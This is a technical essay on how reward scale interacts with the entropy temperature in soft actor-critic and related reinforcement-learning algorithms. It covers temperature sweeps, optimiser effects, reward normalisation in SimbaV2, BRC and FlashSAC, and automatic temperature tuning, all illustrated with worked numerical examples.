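The most obvious difficulty is the unit of reward. In *The Open Ant* (Lupu, Spieler and colleagues, 2026), for example, a four-legged robot with a body 15 cm across learned to walk back and forth. Its reward for each 0.12-second time step was the distance in metres that it moved in the right direction. The fastest policy in simulation moved at 23 cm per second, which gives a reward of only about 0.028 per time step. At a temperature of 0.2, halving the spread of each of the robot's eight motor commands would reduce the entropy bonus by 1.11 per time step, about 40 times the reward for walking at that speed.

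Soft actor-critic learned poorly on the physical robot with a reward scale of 1. When Lupu and colleagues multiplied the rewards by 100, which amounts to measuring distance in centimetres, the robot learned to walk in all five 80-minute trials. Simulations with 30 seeds also showed faster learning at the larger scale. However, their settings include a learning rate for the temperature, which suggests that the algorithm was adjusting the temperature during training. The improvement may therefore not be due to the reward-to-temperature ratio alone. It could also depend on how quickly the temperature adapted and how well the networks fitted very small rewards.

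The number of motors matters too, because the entropies of independent commands add up, while the reward for walking doesn't necessarily grow with the number of motors. At the same temperature, doubling the spread of every command increases the entropy bonus ten times as much for a robot with 20 motors as for a robot with two.

The right temperature can change even within one task, because returns grow as the policy improves. Suppose a walking robot receives a reward of 3 per step, a fall ends the episode, and one of two motor commands raises the chance of a fall by one percentage point. Early in training the robot will soon fall anyway, so its expected remaining return may be only 20, and the extra risk lowers it by 0.2. At $\alpha = 0.2$, the log-odds of choosing the safer command are 1, so the agent favours it by about 2.7 to 1. Once the robot can walk indefinitely, its remaining return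 is about 300 at $\gamma = 0.99$. The same risk then lowers the expected return by 3, the log-odds are 15, and the agent favours the safer command by more than three million to one.

With a fixed temperature, the policy tends to become less random as it improves. A temperature that allows useful variation in a skilled robot may make entropy outweigh the reward when the robot is just starting to learn.

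### Sweeps from 2025 and 2026

The widest recent sweep of fixed temperatures is in *DIME*, by Celik, Li and colleagues (2025). They made soft actor-critic's actor more flexible by replacing its normal distribution with a diffusion model, which produces an action by gradually removing noise from a random sample. They then trained a simulated dog to run, using temperatures from $10^{-12}$ to 0.1 with ten seeds each. The dog did not learn at all at 0.1 and performed best at 0.001. Temperatures of $10^{-5}$ and below led to worse final behaviour, which they attribute to too little exploration.

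The size of the entropy term may explain why $\alpha = 0.1$ failed. The dog has 38 motor commands, so halving the spread of all of them lowers the entropy by about 26 nats. At $\alpha = 0.1$, this lowers the objective by 2.6 units of reward per step, which is more than the task's maximum reward of 1 unit per step. At $\alpha = 0.001$, the reduction is only 0.026. The comparison is rough because DIME maximises a lower bound on the entropy rather than the entropy itself, but the gap is large enough that the conclusion still holds. Celik and colleagues also say that the right temperature depends on the range of rewards and the number of action dimensions, and they adjust it automatically in their main experiments.

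In this task, setting the temperature too high did more harm than setting it too low. Raising it a hundredfold from its best value stopped learning, whereas performance declined gradually as it fell over nine orders of magnitude. In a related algorithm, even removing the entropy term did limited harm. *FERPO* (2026) compares an automatically adjusted temperature with no entropy term on a task in which a simulated humanoid robot follows joystick commands on flat ground. Over eight seeds, the average final return was 34.81 with the entropy term and 30.32 without it, a loss of 13%. A temperature that is too low may do more harm in tasks where early commitment hurts performance, such as the snake and the maze in the soft Q-learning paper, so these results are weak grounds for a general rule to err on the low side.

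The 2018 settings still work well on more familiar benchmarks. *Average-Reward Soft Actor-Critic* (2025) presents a version that maximises average reward per step instead of a discounted sum. For both this version and ordinary soft actor-critic, the researchers used temperatures equivalent to 0.2 for most tasks and 0.05 for Swimmer and Humanoid, in line with the 2018 reward scales. They found that these values worked well throughout, although a separate search could improve results on individual tasks. One or two temperatures can evidently work across benchmarks with similar rewards. These defaults would be a poor guide for the running dog, where the best value was 50 to 200 times lower.

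Other penalties on the policy have similar scale problems. *Effective Reinforcement Learning Control using Conservative Soft Actor-Critic* (2025) adds a penalty for moving away from the previous policy. The penalty's weight, like the temperature, is in units of reward, so both have to change in step with the rewards. In a sweep of the penalty weight on the Walker2d task, with five trials per setting, 0.5 gave the best result, with returns near 4,000. Weights of 0.05 and below led to poorer solutions, and at 5 and above the policy changed so little that learning stagnated.

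These experiments differ in how well they isolate the effect of the reward-to-temperature ratio. The 2018 sweep multiplied the rewards, which changed both the ratio and the size of the numbers the critic had to fit. Celik and colleagues changed only the weight on entropy, which is a cleaner test, although the entropy bonus still enters the critic's targets. None of these sweeps multiplied the rewards and the temperature by the same number. That would be a useful control because it would keep the ratio fixed, so any consistent change in results would have to come from the learning process.

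Carrying the best value from one study to another is also risky. In *Deconstructing Actor-Critic*, Shah, Zhu and colleagues (2026) ran more than 33,000 experiments on a simplified task based on a water treatment plant. They warn that choices such as normalisation, learning rates and entropy schedules can change performance enough to reverse the conclusions of different studies. For instance, the temperature of 0.001 that worked well for the dog might not work well with a different critic.

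### Lowering the temperature on a schedule

If no single temperature suits all of training, a designer can change it by hand along the way. Haarnoja and colleagues did this in the soft Q-learning paper when they adapted the pretrained four-legged robot to particular corridors and mazes. They wanted a nearly deterministic final policy, so they lowered the temperature from 0.1 to 0.001 over the first 20 of 200 training epochs, by about a fifth per epoch. Over the same period they also reduced the sampling network's random inputs to a single fixed input, so the policy did not become less random because of the temperature alone.

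Early value estimates are noisy, which motivated G-learning and is also a reason to start with a high temperature. *Count-Based Temperature Scheduling for Maximum Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (Hu, Abbeel and Fox, 2021) develops this idea for soft Q-learning with finite sets of actions, using the inverse temperature, $\beta = 1/\alpha$. The earlier schedule from G-learning sets $\beta_i = \kappa i$ at training step $i$, so the temperature falls steadily, but the user still has to choose the constant $\kappa$ for each task.

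Hu and colleagues also describe a formula that Fox derived in 2019 for a state with two actions. If the agent's uncertainty about the difference in value between the actions follows a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, then

$$\beta = \frac{2\mu}{\sigma^2}$$

removes the bias that noise would otherwise cause in the value update. For example, an estimated gap of 1 with a standard deviation of 2 gives $\beta = 0.5$, or a temperature of 2. With a hundred times as much data, the variance falls from 4 to 0.04 and the temperature to 0.02.

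This formula adapts to reward scale automatically. Multiplying every reward by $c$ multiplies $\mu$ by $c$ and $\sigma^2$ by $c^2$, so the temperature rises by a factor of $c$, as the equivalence requires. To use the formula, though, the agent needs a good estimate of its own uncertainty.

Count-based scheduling is a simpler substitute. It sets $\beta(s) = \kappa\, n(s)$, where $n(s)$ is roughly the number of times the algorithm has updated its estimates for state $s$. Familiar states get a low temperature, and a state that the agent first reaches late in training still starts with a high one. In a video game almost no screen appears twice, so Hu and colleagues estimate the count from a model that assigns a probability to each screen. If one more viewing raises that probability from $\rho$ to $\rho'$, the estimated count is

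$$n(s) = \frac{\rho\,(1-\rho')}{\rho'-\rho}.$$

If a state accounts for 10 of 100 observations, observing it again raises its share from 10/100 to 11/101, and the formula returns the original count of 10. With $\kappa = 0.01$, the temperature is 1 after 100 updates and 0.01 after 10,000.

Hu and colleagues first tried the method on a chain of five states with noisy rewards. Averaged over 1,000 runs, it learned faster and earned more within 300 episodes than soft Q-learning with any of three fixed temperatures. They then trained agents on six Atari games for 3 million frames, with three runs per setting, and obtained these average scores:

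| Game | Fixed temperature 0.01 | Fixed temperature 0.001 | Count-based schedule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 5.9 | 5.1 | 8.2 |
| Freeway | 14.6 | 22.6 | 25.8 |
| Pong | 17.8 | 16.3 | 17.6 |
| Q*bert | 828 | 565 | 875 |
| Seaquest | 4.0 | 17.2 | 84.6 |
| Space Invaders | 158.9 | 132.3 | 138.9 |

The schedule had the highest average score in four games, and the better of the two fixed temperatures varied from game to game. But most of the gaps are smaller than the standard deviations of the scores. In Q*bert, the schedule beat the better fixed temperature by 47 points, with a standard deviation above 1,200. The agents chose the action with the highest estimated value most of the time and a random one otherwise, so the temperature affected their value estimates but did not directly set how randomly they acted. The results are therefore more relevant to noisy estimates than to the benefits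 of a random policy.

Count-based scheduling still depends on reward scale because $\kappa$ takes over the role of the fixed temperature. If the designer multiplies every reward by 100, $\kappa$ has to be 100 times smaller to keep the same balance. The aims of a schedule can also conflict. Lowering the temperature over training keeps the policy from relying too heavily on early estimates, but keeping the policy equally random may require raising the temperature as returns grow.

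A newer approach is to lower the target entropy during training and let the algorithm find the temperature, as in the version of soft actor-critic in *Revisiting Critic Estimation in Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms* (2026). The designer sets the entropy schedule in nats, which do not depend on the unit of reward.

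## Does the equivalence still hold with neural networks and reward normalisation?

Two setups with the same reward-to-temperature ratio still have the same optimal policy when they use neural networks, but training can lead to different policies. Reward normalisation changes the reward scale during training, so the ratio changes too unless the temperature changes in proportion.

### Where the training of two equivalent setups diverges

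Suppose a robot with six motor commands is trained with a temperature of 0.2 and a discount factor of 0.99. A second version multiplies the rewards and the temperature by 100, so its temperature is 20 and its correct soft Q-values are 100 times larger. Both versions start with identical networks.

A new critic has small random weights, so its outputs are close to zero and differ between actions only by chance. Suppose it rates one action 0.1 above another. The proof of the equivalence requires the enlarged Q-values to start at 100 times the original ones, but the gap is 0.1 in both versions. It implies log-odds of 0.5 at a temperature of 0.2, and 0.005 at a temperature of 20. If the rewards and temperature were instead divided by 100, the temperature would be 0.002 and the same gap would imply log-odds of 50, so the actor would start moving towards an almost deterministic policy based on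 noise.

The critic's targets also differ. If the early policy is close to uniform and each command lies between −1 and 1, the policy's entropy is about 4.2 nats per step. The entropy bonuses from later steps add up to about 82 units in the original version and 8,200 in the enlarged one. The critic's estimates have to rise from zero to values of that size before it has learned anything about the task.

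How fast the critic's output climbs depends on the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into changes of the weights. The critic's loss is the squared gap between its output and the target, so the gradient is proportional to the gap. Plain gradient descent changes each weight by the gradient times a learning rate, so larger targets produce larger updates. This preserves the equivalence for a linear critic, which is a weighted sum of fixed features, if all its weights start at zero. Given the same data, the scaled-up critic's weights are then 100 times the original critic's after every update.

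This pattern doesn't hold for networks with hidden layers. To fit targets 100 times larger, a network needs only to make its last layer's weights 100 times larger. But the gradients for the earlier layers are about 100 times larger at first, and 10,000 times larger once the last layer has grown, because the error and the last layer's weights each contribute a factor of 100. A learning rate that works at the original scale can therefore make training unstable at the larger one.

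### Adam, clipping and weight decay

Soft actor-critic usually runs with Adam, an optimiser that largely ignores the size of gradients. Kingma and Ba (2014), in *Adam*, keep two running averages for every weight, one of its gradient ($m$) and one of its squared gradient ($v$). After a correction for the first few steps, the change in the weight is

$$\Delta\theta = -\eta\,\frac{m}{\sqrt{v}+\epsilon},$$

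where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\epsilon$ is a small constant, by default $10^{-8}$. Multiplying every gradient by the same number multiplies $m$ and $\sqrt{v}$ equally, so the number cancels apart from the effect of $\epsilon$. The size of a step is at most roughly $\eta$. Not every adaptive optimiser works this way. *Scaling Exponents Across Parameterizations and Optimizers* (2024) contrasts Adam with Adafactor, whose steps also grow with the size of the weights.

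With Adam, the hidden layers take steps of similar size in both versions of the robot's setup. The problem is now in the last layer, whose weights must change 100 times as much in the enlarged version with steps that are no larger. Suppose this layer has 256 inputs of size about 1 and the learning rate is 0.0003. One step can then change the output by at most about 0.077. If only this layer changed, reaching a target of 82 would take at least 1,070 steps, and reaching 8,200 would take at least 107,000. The hidden layers also change, so the real difference should be smaller, but the enlarged critic still has much further to go.

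When rewards are very small, $\epsilon$ affects the step size. A steady gradient of $10^{-6}$ produces 99% of a full step, but one of $10^{-9}$ produces only 9%.

*Unit Scaling* (2023) gives two conditions for Adam's insensitivity to be exact: $\epsilon$ must be zero, and the factor multiplying each weight's gradient must stay constant throughout training. The enlarged setup does not meet the second condition because the factor for its hidden layers rises from about 100 to 10,000.

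A simple fix is to multiply the critic network's output by 100, along with the reward and temperature. The network then only has to predict the original, smaller values. Throughout training, every critic gradient is 10,000 times larger and every actor gradient is 100 times larger. With $\epsilon$ at zero, Adam cancels both factors, so both versions produce the same sequence of policies. The difficulty therefore comes from requiring a network to output values far from the size it naturally produces.

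Gradient clipping, a common addition to the optimiser, makes the reward scale matter again. It shrinks any gradient whose overall length exceeds a threshold. With a threshold of 1, a gradient of length 0.5 passes unchanged, but if larger rewards increase its length to 50, clipping shrinks it fiftyfold. Adam would cancel this if every gradient shrank by the same factor, but clipping shrinks gradients most for the batches with the largest errors, which reduces those batches' influence on learning. *Discrete Sequential Prediction of Continuous Actions for Deep RL* (2017) searched over settings for DDPG and chose a reward scale of 0.01 for both the Hopper and Cheetah tasks, but clipping thresholds of 8.49 and 0.600 respectively. The search varied more than ten other settings, so some of the difference between the thresholds may be chance.

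Weight decay penalises large weights. According to *Remember and Forget for Experience Replay* (2018), the size of the rewards can determine whether this penalty is negligible or outweighs the critic's prediction error. In the enlarged setup, the same relative error gives a squared error 10,000 times larger, while the penalty on a given hidden weight stays the same.

### Two ways of writing the actor's loss

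The actor's loss also comes in two forms, which have the same minimum:

$$\alpha \log \pi(a|s) - Q(s,a) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \log \pi(a|s) - \frac{Q(s,a)}{\alpha}.$$

The left-hand form is $\alpha$ times the right-hand one. When the rewards, the temperature and the critic's values all grow by a factor of 100, the left-hand form's gradient does too, but the right-hand form's does not change. The choice of form would therefore matter a lot with plain gradient descent, but it hardly matters with Adam while the temperature is constant.

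If the temperature changes during training, the left-hand form keeps the gradient from the critic in reward units, whereas the right-hand form divides it by $\alpha$, so it grows as $\alpha$ falls. Adam can adapt to slow changes, because its running average of squared gradients covers roughly the last 1,000 steps at the default setting, but a clipping threshold does not adapt. The original soft actor-critic paper used the right-hand form, with the temperature folded into the rewards, and later versions mostly use the left-hand one, so anyone copying a clipping threshold between implementations needs to check which form each uses.

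All of this follows from the update rules, but it doesn't show how much performance would change in a real task. The best evidence on the size of that change comes from an older algorithm.

### Reward scale in an algorithm with no entropy term

DDPG has no entropy bonus, so multiplying its rewards by a positive constant does not change the optimal policy. Its exploration noise does not depend on reward units either. Any effect of reward scale on DDPG must therefore come from the learning process.

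Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, trained DDPG at several reward scales, with five random seeds per setting. On the simulated HalfCheetah robot, DDPG failed to learn at scales below 0.01. The effect of reward scale changed when they added layer normalisation, which rescales the signals inside the network to a standard size. They took this as a sign that the cause lies in deep networks and gradient-based training. They found inconsistent results across other tasks and scales, and offered no general rule for choosing a scale.

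The best reported scale varies even for this one robot. Earlier work had reported 0.1 as the best value for DDPG, but *Reproducibility of Benchmarked Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks for Continuous Control* (2017) found much higher returns on HalfCheetah without rescaling, and the search described above settled on 0.01 for its Cheetah task. This hundredfold spread is not surprising, because the implementations differed in their networks and learning rates, but it suggests that a good reward scale for DDPG is specific to a whole implementation rather than to a task.

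The critic in soft actor-critic learns in much the same way, so some of the gains from rescaling rewards may be unrelated to entropy. Henderson and colleagues called for a more principled solution than rescaling by hand, and most recent work uses automatic normalisation instead.

### Why newer critics need normalised rewards

Several recent descendants of soft actor-critic have a critic that predicts a probability distribution over returns instead of a single number. *Hyperspherical Normalization for Scalable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) introduces one of these, SimbaV2, which was built to train larger networks stably. Its critic assigns a probability to each of 101 possible returns, evenly spaced from −5 to 5, and the Q-value is the average of those returns weighted by their probabilities.

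Such a critic is trained as a classifier. The loss compares the predicted probabilities with a target distribution, and the gradient at each output is the difference between two probabilities, so its size never exceeds 1. With squared error, a very large reward can produce a very large gradient.

The critic can only represent returns within a fixed range. If the true returns of two actions are 40 and 60, a critic whose range ends at 5 rates both at 5, so the actor can't learn which is better. If returns are tiny, they all fall between neighbouring values on the critic's list, which are 0.1 apart. Choosing a new range for each task would require knowing the achievable returns in advance. SimbaV2 instead keeps the range fixed and rescales the rewards.

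### The normaliser in SimbaV2 and FlashSAC

SimbaV2 keeps a running total $D_t$ of the rewards so far in the episode, with older ones discounted, and divides each reward by a number $N_t$:

$$D_t = \gamma D_{t-1} + r_t, \qquad N_t = \max\!\Big(\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(D) + \delta},\; \frac{D_{\max}}{L}\Big), \qquad \bar r_t = \frac{r_t}{N_t}.$$

Here $\mathrm{Var}(D)$ is a running estimate of the variance of these totals, $D_{\max}$ is the largest total so far, $L = 5$ is the top of the critic's range, and $\delta$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. (The paper prints $1-\gamma$ in place of $\gamma$ in the first formula, probably by mistake, since that version would discard nearly all past reward.)

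Dividing by the standard deviation is enough when returns vary a lot. The $D_{\max}/L$ term is for agents that do well every time, whose returns are large but vary little. Suppose all the totals are close to 200, with a standard deviation of 5. Dividing by 5 would give returns of about 40, eight times the critic's limit, but the $D_{\max}/L$ term raises the divisor to about 40, which gives returns of about 5. When Lee and colleagues removed the term, returns exceeded the critic's limit and training broke down on easy tasks such as balancing a pole on a cart. They do not subtract the average reward, because shifting every reward by a constant can change the optimal policy when episodes vary in length.

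They tested the parts of this design on 57 simulated tasks, with three seeds per version:

| Version | All 57 tasks | MuJoCo (5 tasks) | Easier DeepMind Control tasks (21) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full SimbaV2 | 0.892 | 1.617 | 0.874 |
| No reward scaling | 0.852 | 1.395 | 0.852 |
| No bound on returns | 0.868 | 1.620 | 0.824 |
| Squared-error loss | 0.846 | 1.343 | 0.868 |

Removing reward scaling lowered performance by 4% on average and by 14% on the MuJoCo robots, whose rewards vary most. The 95% confidence intervals for the overall averages overlap, so the three weaker versions can't be ranked with much confidence. SimbaV2 also adjusts its temperature automatically, which could have offset some of the change in the reward-to-temperature ratio. I therefore read the table mainly as evidence about how well the critic learns.

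FlashSAC divides rewards by the same formula, for the same reason. Kim and colleagues added its components in stages on four simulated robot tasks, and performance and stability improved with the additions. However, they added the distributional critic and reward scaling in the same stage, so the experiment can't separate their effects. They also show the results only as curves.

### How BRC makes room for entropy

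SimbaV2 and FlashSAC compute their divisor from rewards alone, but a soft Q-function also includes entropy bonuses, which can be large. With 19 motor commands, a nearly uniform policy has an entropy of about 13 nats per step. At SimbaV2's initial temperature of 0.01 and $\gamma = 0.99$, the discounted bonuses from later steps would add up to about 13, well above the critic's limit of 5, before counting any reward.

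BRC is a version of soft actor-critic that trains one large network on many tasks at once, and its normaliser allows for entropy. Nauman, Cygan and colleagues (2025), in *Bigger, Regularized, Categorical*, record the largest absolute return $G_{\max}$ seen so far in each task, counting from every state of every finished episode. If an episode stops at a time limit, the critic's estimate fills in the rest. They then compute

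$$\bar r = \frac{L\,r}{G_{\max} + \lambda}, \qquad \lambda = \frac{\alpha H}{1-\gamma},$$

where $L = 10$ is the top of the critic's range and $H$ is the policy's average entropy in that task. The correction $\lambda$ is the value of receiving the bonus $\alpha H$ at every step forever. If rewards can contribute up to $G_{\max}$ and entropy up to $\lambda$, then dividing their sum by $G_{\max} + \lambda$ and multiplying by $L$ gives at most $L$.

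Nauman and colleagues say that this guarantees bounded returns, but the argument works only if the $\alpha$ in $\lambda$ is in the original reward units. The algorithm learns from normalised rewards, so the temperature it uses in training is in normalised units, and Nauman and colleagues give no conversion. Suppose $G_{\max}$ is 1,000, the entropy is 1 nat, $\gamma$ is 0.99 and $\alpha$ is 0.1, so $\lambda$ is 10. The normalised rewards then contribute up to 9.9 to the return. If $\alpha$ is in original units, the entropy bonuses add 0.1 after conversion, and the total is 10, which is the limit. If $\alpha$ is already in normalised units, they add 10, and the total is 19.9, almost twice the limit.

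Negative entropy, which is common with continuous actions, causes a different problem because it makes the divisor smaller. With an entropy of −5 nats, the same temperature and discount factor, and a $G_{\max}$ of 100, $\lambda$ is −50. The rewards alone can then reach 20. Using the average entropy is also an approximation, since the policy may be more random than average in some states. The correction probably helps keep values in range, but it doesn't strictly guarantee this.

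Normalising each task separately also helps when tasks share a temperature. Without it, tasks with larger rewards have a higher reward-to-temperature ratio and dominate the critic's squared-error loss. Nauman and colleagues measured large differences between nine humanoid tasks in loss, gradient size and policy entropy. Normalisation with squared error reduced these differences only partly, and adding the classification loss reduced them more.

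They also estimated how much each component of BRC contributed to performance, using Shapley values, which average a component's contribution over every order of adding the components. The larger critic accounted for 62% of the improvement. The other 38% came jointly from the classification loss, which they combined with reward normalisation, and a component that identifies the current task to the network. As with FlashSAC, there is no separate figure for normalisation.

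### How normalisation changes the temperature

Dividing every reward by $N$ is the same as using a reward scale of $1/N$. By the equivalence, an algorithm that does this and keeps its temperature at $\alpha$ has the same optimal policy as one with the original rewards and a temperature of $N\alpha$. The algorithm's effective temperature, in the original reward units, is therefore $N\alpha$.

If the designer multiplies all rewards by 100 before training, the divisor in SimbaV2 or FlashSAC also becomes 100 times larger, apart from the tiny constant. The normalised rewards therefore don't change, and neither does anything else the networks receive. The choice between metres and centimetres, which mattered for the small walking robot in the previous section, would make practically no difference.

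But $N$ also grows as the agent gets better at the task. In the earlier example, the walking robot's expected remaining return rose from 20 to 300 as it learned, and it could choose a command that raised the risk of a fall by one percentage point. Suppose 20 and 300 are also the largest totals the normaliser has recorded at those two stages, the $D_{\max}/L$ term sets the divisor, with $L = 5$, and the temperature for normalised rewards stays at 0.05.

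| | Early in training | Once it can walk |
|---|---|---|
| Largest total so far | 20 | 300 |
| Divisor $N$ | 4 | 60 |
| Effective temperature, in original units | 0.2 | 3 |
| Cost of the extra risk, in original units | 0.2 | 3 |
| Log-odds of the safer command | 1 | 1 |
| Log-odds if the temperature had stayed at 0.2 in original units | 1 | 15 |

Without normalisation, the skilled robot would almost never take the extra risk, but with it the robot still chooses the riskier command 27% of the time, because the effective temperature has risen in proportion to the stakes. This may be useful while the robot still has something to discover, but it makes the robot walk poorly. The designer never changed $\alpha$, which would appear in the training log as a constant 0.05.

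A single faulty episode can also distort the divisor. A maximum never falls, so a simulator fault that once produced a total of 3,000 would keep $N$ at 600 or more for the rest of training. The effective temperature would be at least 30, and the log-odds of the safer command would drop to 0.1. A standard deviation is less sensitive to one odd episode, but it can lag. Xia and Li (2025) point out in *K-Score*, a paper on a different family of algorithms, that an average over all past returns falls behind the current reward scale as the policy improves.

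Each change in $N$ also disturbs the critic. When the divisor doubles, the part of the correct Q-values that comes from rewards halves, but the network keeps outputting the old values until it adjusts. BRC normalises rewards when it draws them from memory, which puts old and new experiences on the same scale but does not update the critic's existing estimates.

SimbaV2, BRC and FlashSAC all tune $\alpha$ during training, which can compensate for a drifting divisor. How well this works depends on the tuning rule and how fast it adjusts $\alpha$.

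### What a paper should report

Comparing temperatures between methods requires knowing their reward divisors. SimbaV2 starts at a temperature of 0.01 and BRC at 0.1. If the largest return so far is 300 in both cases, and the max term again sets SimbaV2's divisor, then the divisors are 60 for SimbaV2 and about 30 for BRC, ignoring BRC's entropy correction. The effective temperatures are therefore 0.6 and about 3. They differ by a factor of about five rather than ten, and both are far above the reported values.

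The most useful quantity to report is $N\alpha$ throughout training, or at least at the start and end, along with the formula for $N$ and any constant that multiplies the rewards before normalisation. To judge whether a given temperature is high or low, readers also need the typical reward per step, the discount factor and the number of motor commands.

Step length also matters. On most of its benchmarks, SimbaV2 repeats each action for two simulator steps, whereas BRC chooses a new action at every step. An agent that repeats each action for two steps usually collects the reward from both but only one entropy bonus, so the same effective temperature puts about half as much weight on randomness per second of simulated time.

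Reproducing the training run, not just the objective, also requires knowing the optimiser and its $\epsilon$, any clipping threshold or weight decay, and the form of the actor's loss.

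## How does automatic temperature tuning work, and does it remove the reward-scale problem?

With automatic temperature tuning, the designer chooses how random the policy should be on average, and the algorithm adjusts $\alpha$ during training until the policy is that random. At the exact solution, this cancels the reward scale. The scale still matters during training because $\alpha$ needs a starting value in units of reward and takes time to adjust, and because the critic has to fit values that grow with the rewards.

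### Entropy as a constraint

Haarnoja and colleagues introduced the method in *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications*, because the right temperature differs between tasks and changes as the policy improves. Instead of paying the agent for entropy at a fixed rate, they look for the policy with the highest return among those that are random enough:

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t r_t\Big] \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_\pi\big[-\log \pi(a_t|s_t)\big] \ge \bar H \;\text{ for every } t.$$

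Here $\bar H$ is the target entropy in nats. *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications* sets it to $-1$ per action dimension. The paper sets no upper limit on entropy because randomness normally reduces reward, and the best policy therefore has no more of it than the constraint requires.

### Why the temperature is a Lagrange multiplier

At the last time step $T$ there is no future to consider, so only the final reward matters. The Lagrangian adds the constraint to the objective with a multiplier $\alpha \ge 0$:

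$$L(\pi,\alpha) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[r_T] + \alpha\big(\mathbb{E}_\pi[-\log\pi(a_T|s_T)] - \bar H\big).$$

For a fixed policy, suppose we choose $\alpha \ge 0$ to minimise $L$. If the policy's entropy is below the target, the bracket is negative, so raising $\alpha$ lowers $L$ without limit. If the entropy is above the target, the minimum is at $\alpha = 0$, which leaves only the reward. Maximising this minimum over policies is therefore the same as solving the constrained problem.

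The order of the two choices can also be swapped, so that the opponent sets $\alpha$ first and the policy responds:

$$\max_{\pi:\,H(\pi)\ge\bar H} \mathbb{E}_\pi[r_T] = \min_{\alpha\ge 0}\,\max_\pi\, L(\pi,\alpha).$$

This property, called strong duality, holds here because expected reward is linear in the action probabilities and entropy is concave, provided that at least one policy has more entropy than the target. For a given $\alpha$, the term $-\alpha\bar H$ is the same for every policy, so the inner problem is to maximise reward plus $\alpha$ times entropy. This is the maximum-entropy objective, with the multiplier $\alpha$ as its temperature.

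Haarnoja and colleagues solve for earlier time steps by working backwards, using the soft Q-function in place of the final reward. In the exact solution, each step has its own multiplier $\alpha_t$. The practical algorithm uses one $\alpha$ for all steps and adds discounting, so it solves the original problem only approximately. The guarantee also requires that any mixture of allowed policies is itself an allowed policy. An actor that outputs normal distributions doesn't meet this requirement, because a mixture of two different normal distributions is not normal.

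### How the algorithm updates the temperature

The outer minimisation gives the loss for $\alpha$:

$$J(\alpha) = \mathbb{E}_{s\sim D,\,a\sim\pi}\big[-\alpha\log\pi(a|s) - \alpha\bar H\big].$$

The derivative of the temperature loss with respect to $\alpha$ is the policy's average entropy minus the target. Gradient descent moves against the derivative, so $\alpha$ rises when the policy is less random than the target and falls when it is more random. Rewards do not appear in this loss, so they affect $\alpha$ only by changing the policy.

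In theory, one would find the best policy at the current $\alpha$, adjust $\alpha$ slightly, and repeat. Soft actor-critic instead alternates single gradient steps on the critics, the actor and $\alpha$. Haarnoja and colleagues note that this kind of shortcut is proven to converge only under convexity assumptions that neural networks do not meet, but report that it works in practice. The loss for $\alpha$ is averaged over the replay memory $D$, which includes states that older policies visited. The current policy can therefore meet the entropy target on average over stored states while having entropy above or below it in the states it now reaches.

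The multiplier $\alpha$ must not be negative, but a gradient step on $\alpha$ could take it below zero. Most implementations therefore learn $\beta = \log\alpha$ and compute $\alpha = e^\beta$, which is always positive. A step in $\beta$ also changes $\alpha$ by a percentage rather than a fixed number of reward units, which is useful because the right value of $\alpha$ can vary by several orders of magnitude.

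There are two common losses for $\beta$. Write $H$ for the average entropy over the batch. The first substitutes $e^\beta$ into $J$, and the second replaces $\alpha$ in the loss with $\beta$:

$$e^\beta\,(H - \bar H) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \beta\,(H - \bar H).$$

Sabatini and colleagues give the second loss in their text and the first in their pseudocode. Both are stationary when the entropy equals the target, but the gradient of the first is $\alpha$ times as large. With the first loss and plain gradient descent, multiplying the rewards and the temperature by 100 would make the steps in $\log\alpha$ 100 times larger, and a temperature close to zero would hardly move. Kobayashi (2023), in *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithm with Truly-satisfied Inequality Constraint*, avoids the vanishing gradient by applying the gradient for $\alpha$ directly to $\beta$, which gives the same step as the second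 loss. The choice of loss matters less with Adam.

### Why the reward scale cancels

Multiplying every reward by a positive constant $c$ multiplies the return of every policy by $c$ and leaves its entropy unchanged. The same policies therefore satisfy the entropy constraint and rank in the same order by return, so the best policy is the same.

The multiplier does change. With the new rewards and a multiplier $\alpha'$, the Lagrangian is

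$$c\,\mathbb{E}_\pi[r] + \alpha'(H(\pi)-\bar H) = c\Big(\mathbb{E}_\pi[r] + \frac{\alpha'}{c}(H(\pi)-\bar H)\Big).$$

This is $c$ times the original Lagrangian with a multiplier of $\alpha'/c$. If $\alpha$ solved the original problem, $c\alpha$ solves the new one, so the reward-to-temperature ratio is unchanged. The same argument applies to multi-step problems, with the return in place of the single reward.

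Automatic tuning also compensates for reward normalisation. If a normaliser divides the rewards by $N$, tuning also divides the temperature by $N$, so the effective temperature $N\alpha$ does not depend on $N$. The upward drift in effective temperature described in the previous section therefore comes from holding $\alpha$ fixed, and tuning can correct it if $\alpha$ adjusts fast enough.

Other algorithms use constraints for the same reason. *SPO* (2024) presents a planning method that keeps each new policy close to the old one by setting a maximum distance between them. The paper reports that the weight on a distance penalty was hard to choose, because the reward and the penalty are on arbitrary scales, and that the fixed maximum is less sensitive to reward scale in practice.

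### An example with two actions

An agent chooses once between action A, with reward 1, and action B, with reward 0, and its target entropy is 0.5 nats. A policy that takes A 80% of the time has an entropy of 0.50 nats, so it is the best policy that meets the target. Its log-odds are $\log(0.8/0.2) = 1.386$. Since the log-odds equal the reward gap divided by the temperature $\alpha$, $\alpha$ must be $1/1.386 = 0.72$. If the reward for A is 10 instead, the best policy still takes A 80% of the time, and $\alpha$ is 7.2.

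| Reward gap | Temperature | Probability of A | Entropy (nats) | Next change in temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.993 | 0.04 | Rises |
| 1 | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.50 | None |
| 1 | 1 | 0.73 | 0.58 | Falls |
| 10 | 1 | 0.99995 | 0.0005 | Rises |
| 10 | 7.2 | 0.80 | 0.50 | None |

A fixed temperature of 1 gives a fairly random policy in one case and an almost deterministic one in the other, while automatic tuning gives the same policy in both.

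### Temperature as the price of entropy

At the solution, $\alpha$ is the amount of reward the agent gives up for one more nat of entropy. Economists call a multiplier of this kind a shadow price. In the example with a gap of 1, raising the target from 0.50 to 0.51 nats lowers the probability of A by about 0.0072, and the expected reward falls by the same amount, or about 0.72 units of reward per nat. With a gap of 10, the same increase in entropy lowers the expected reward by ten times as much.

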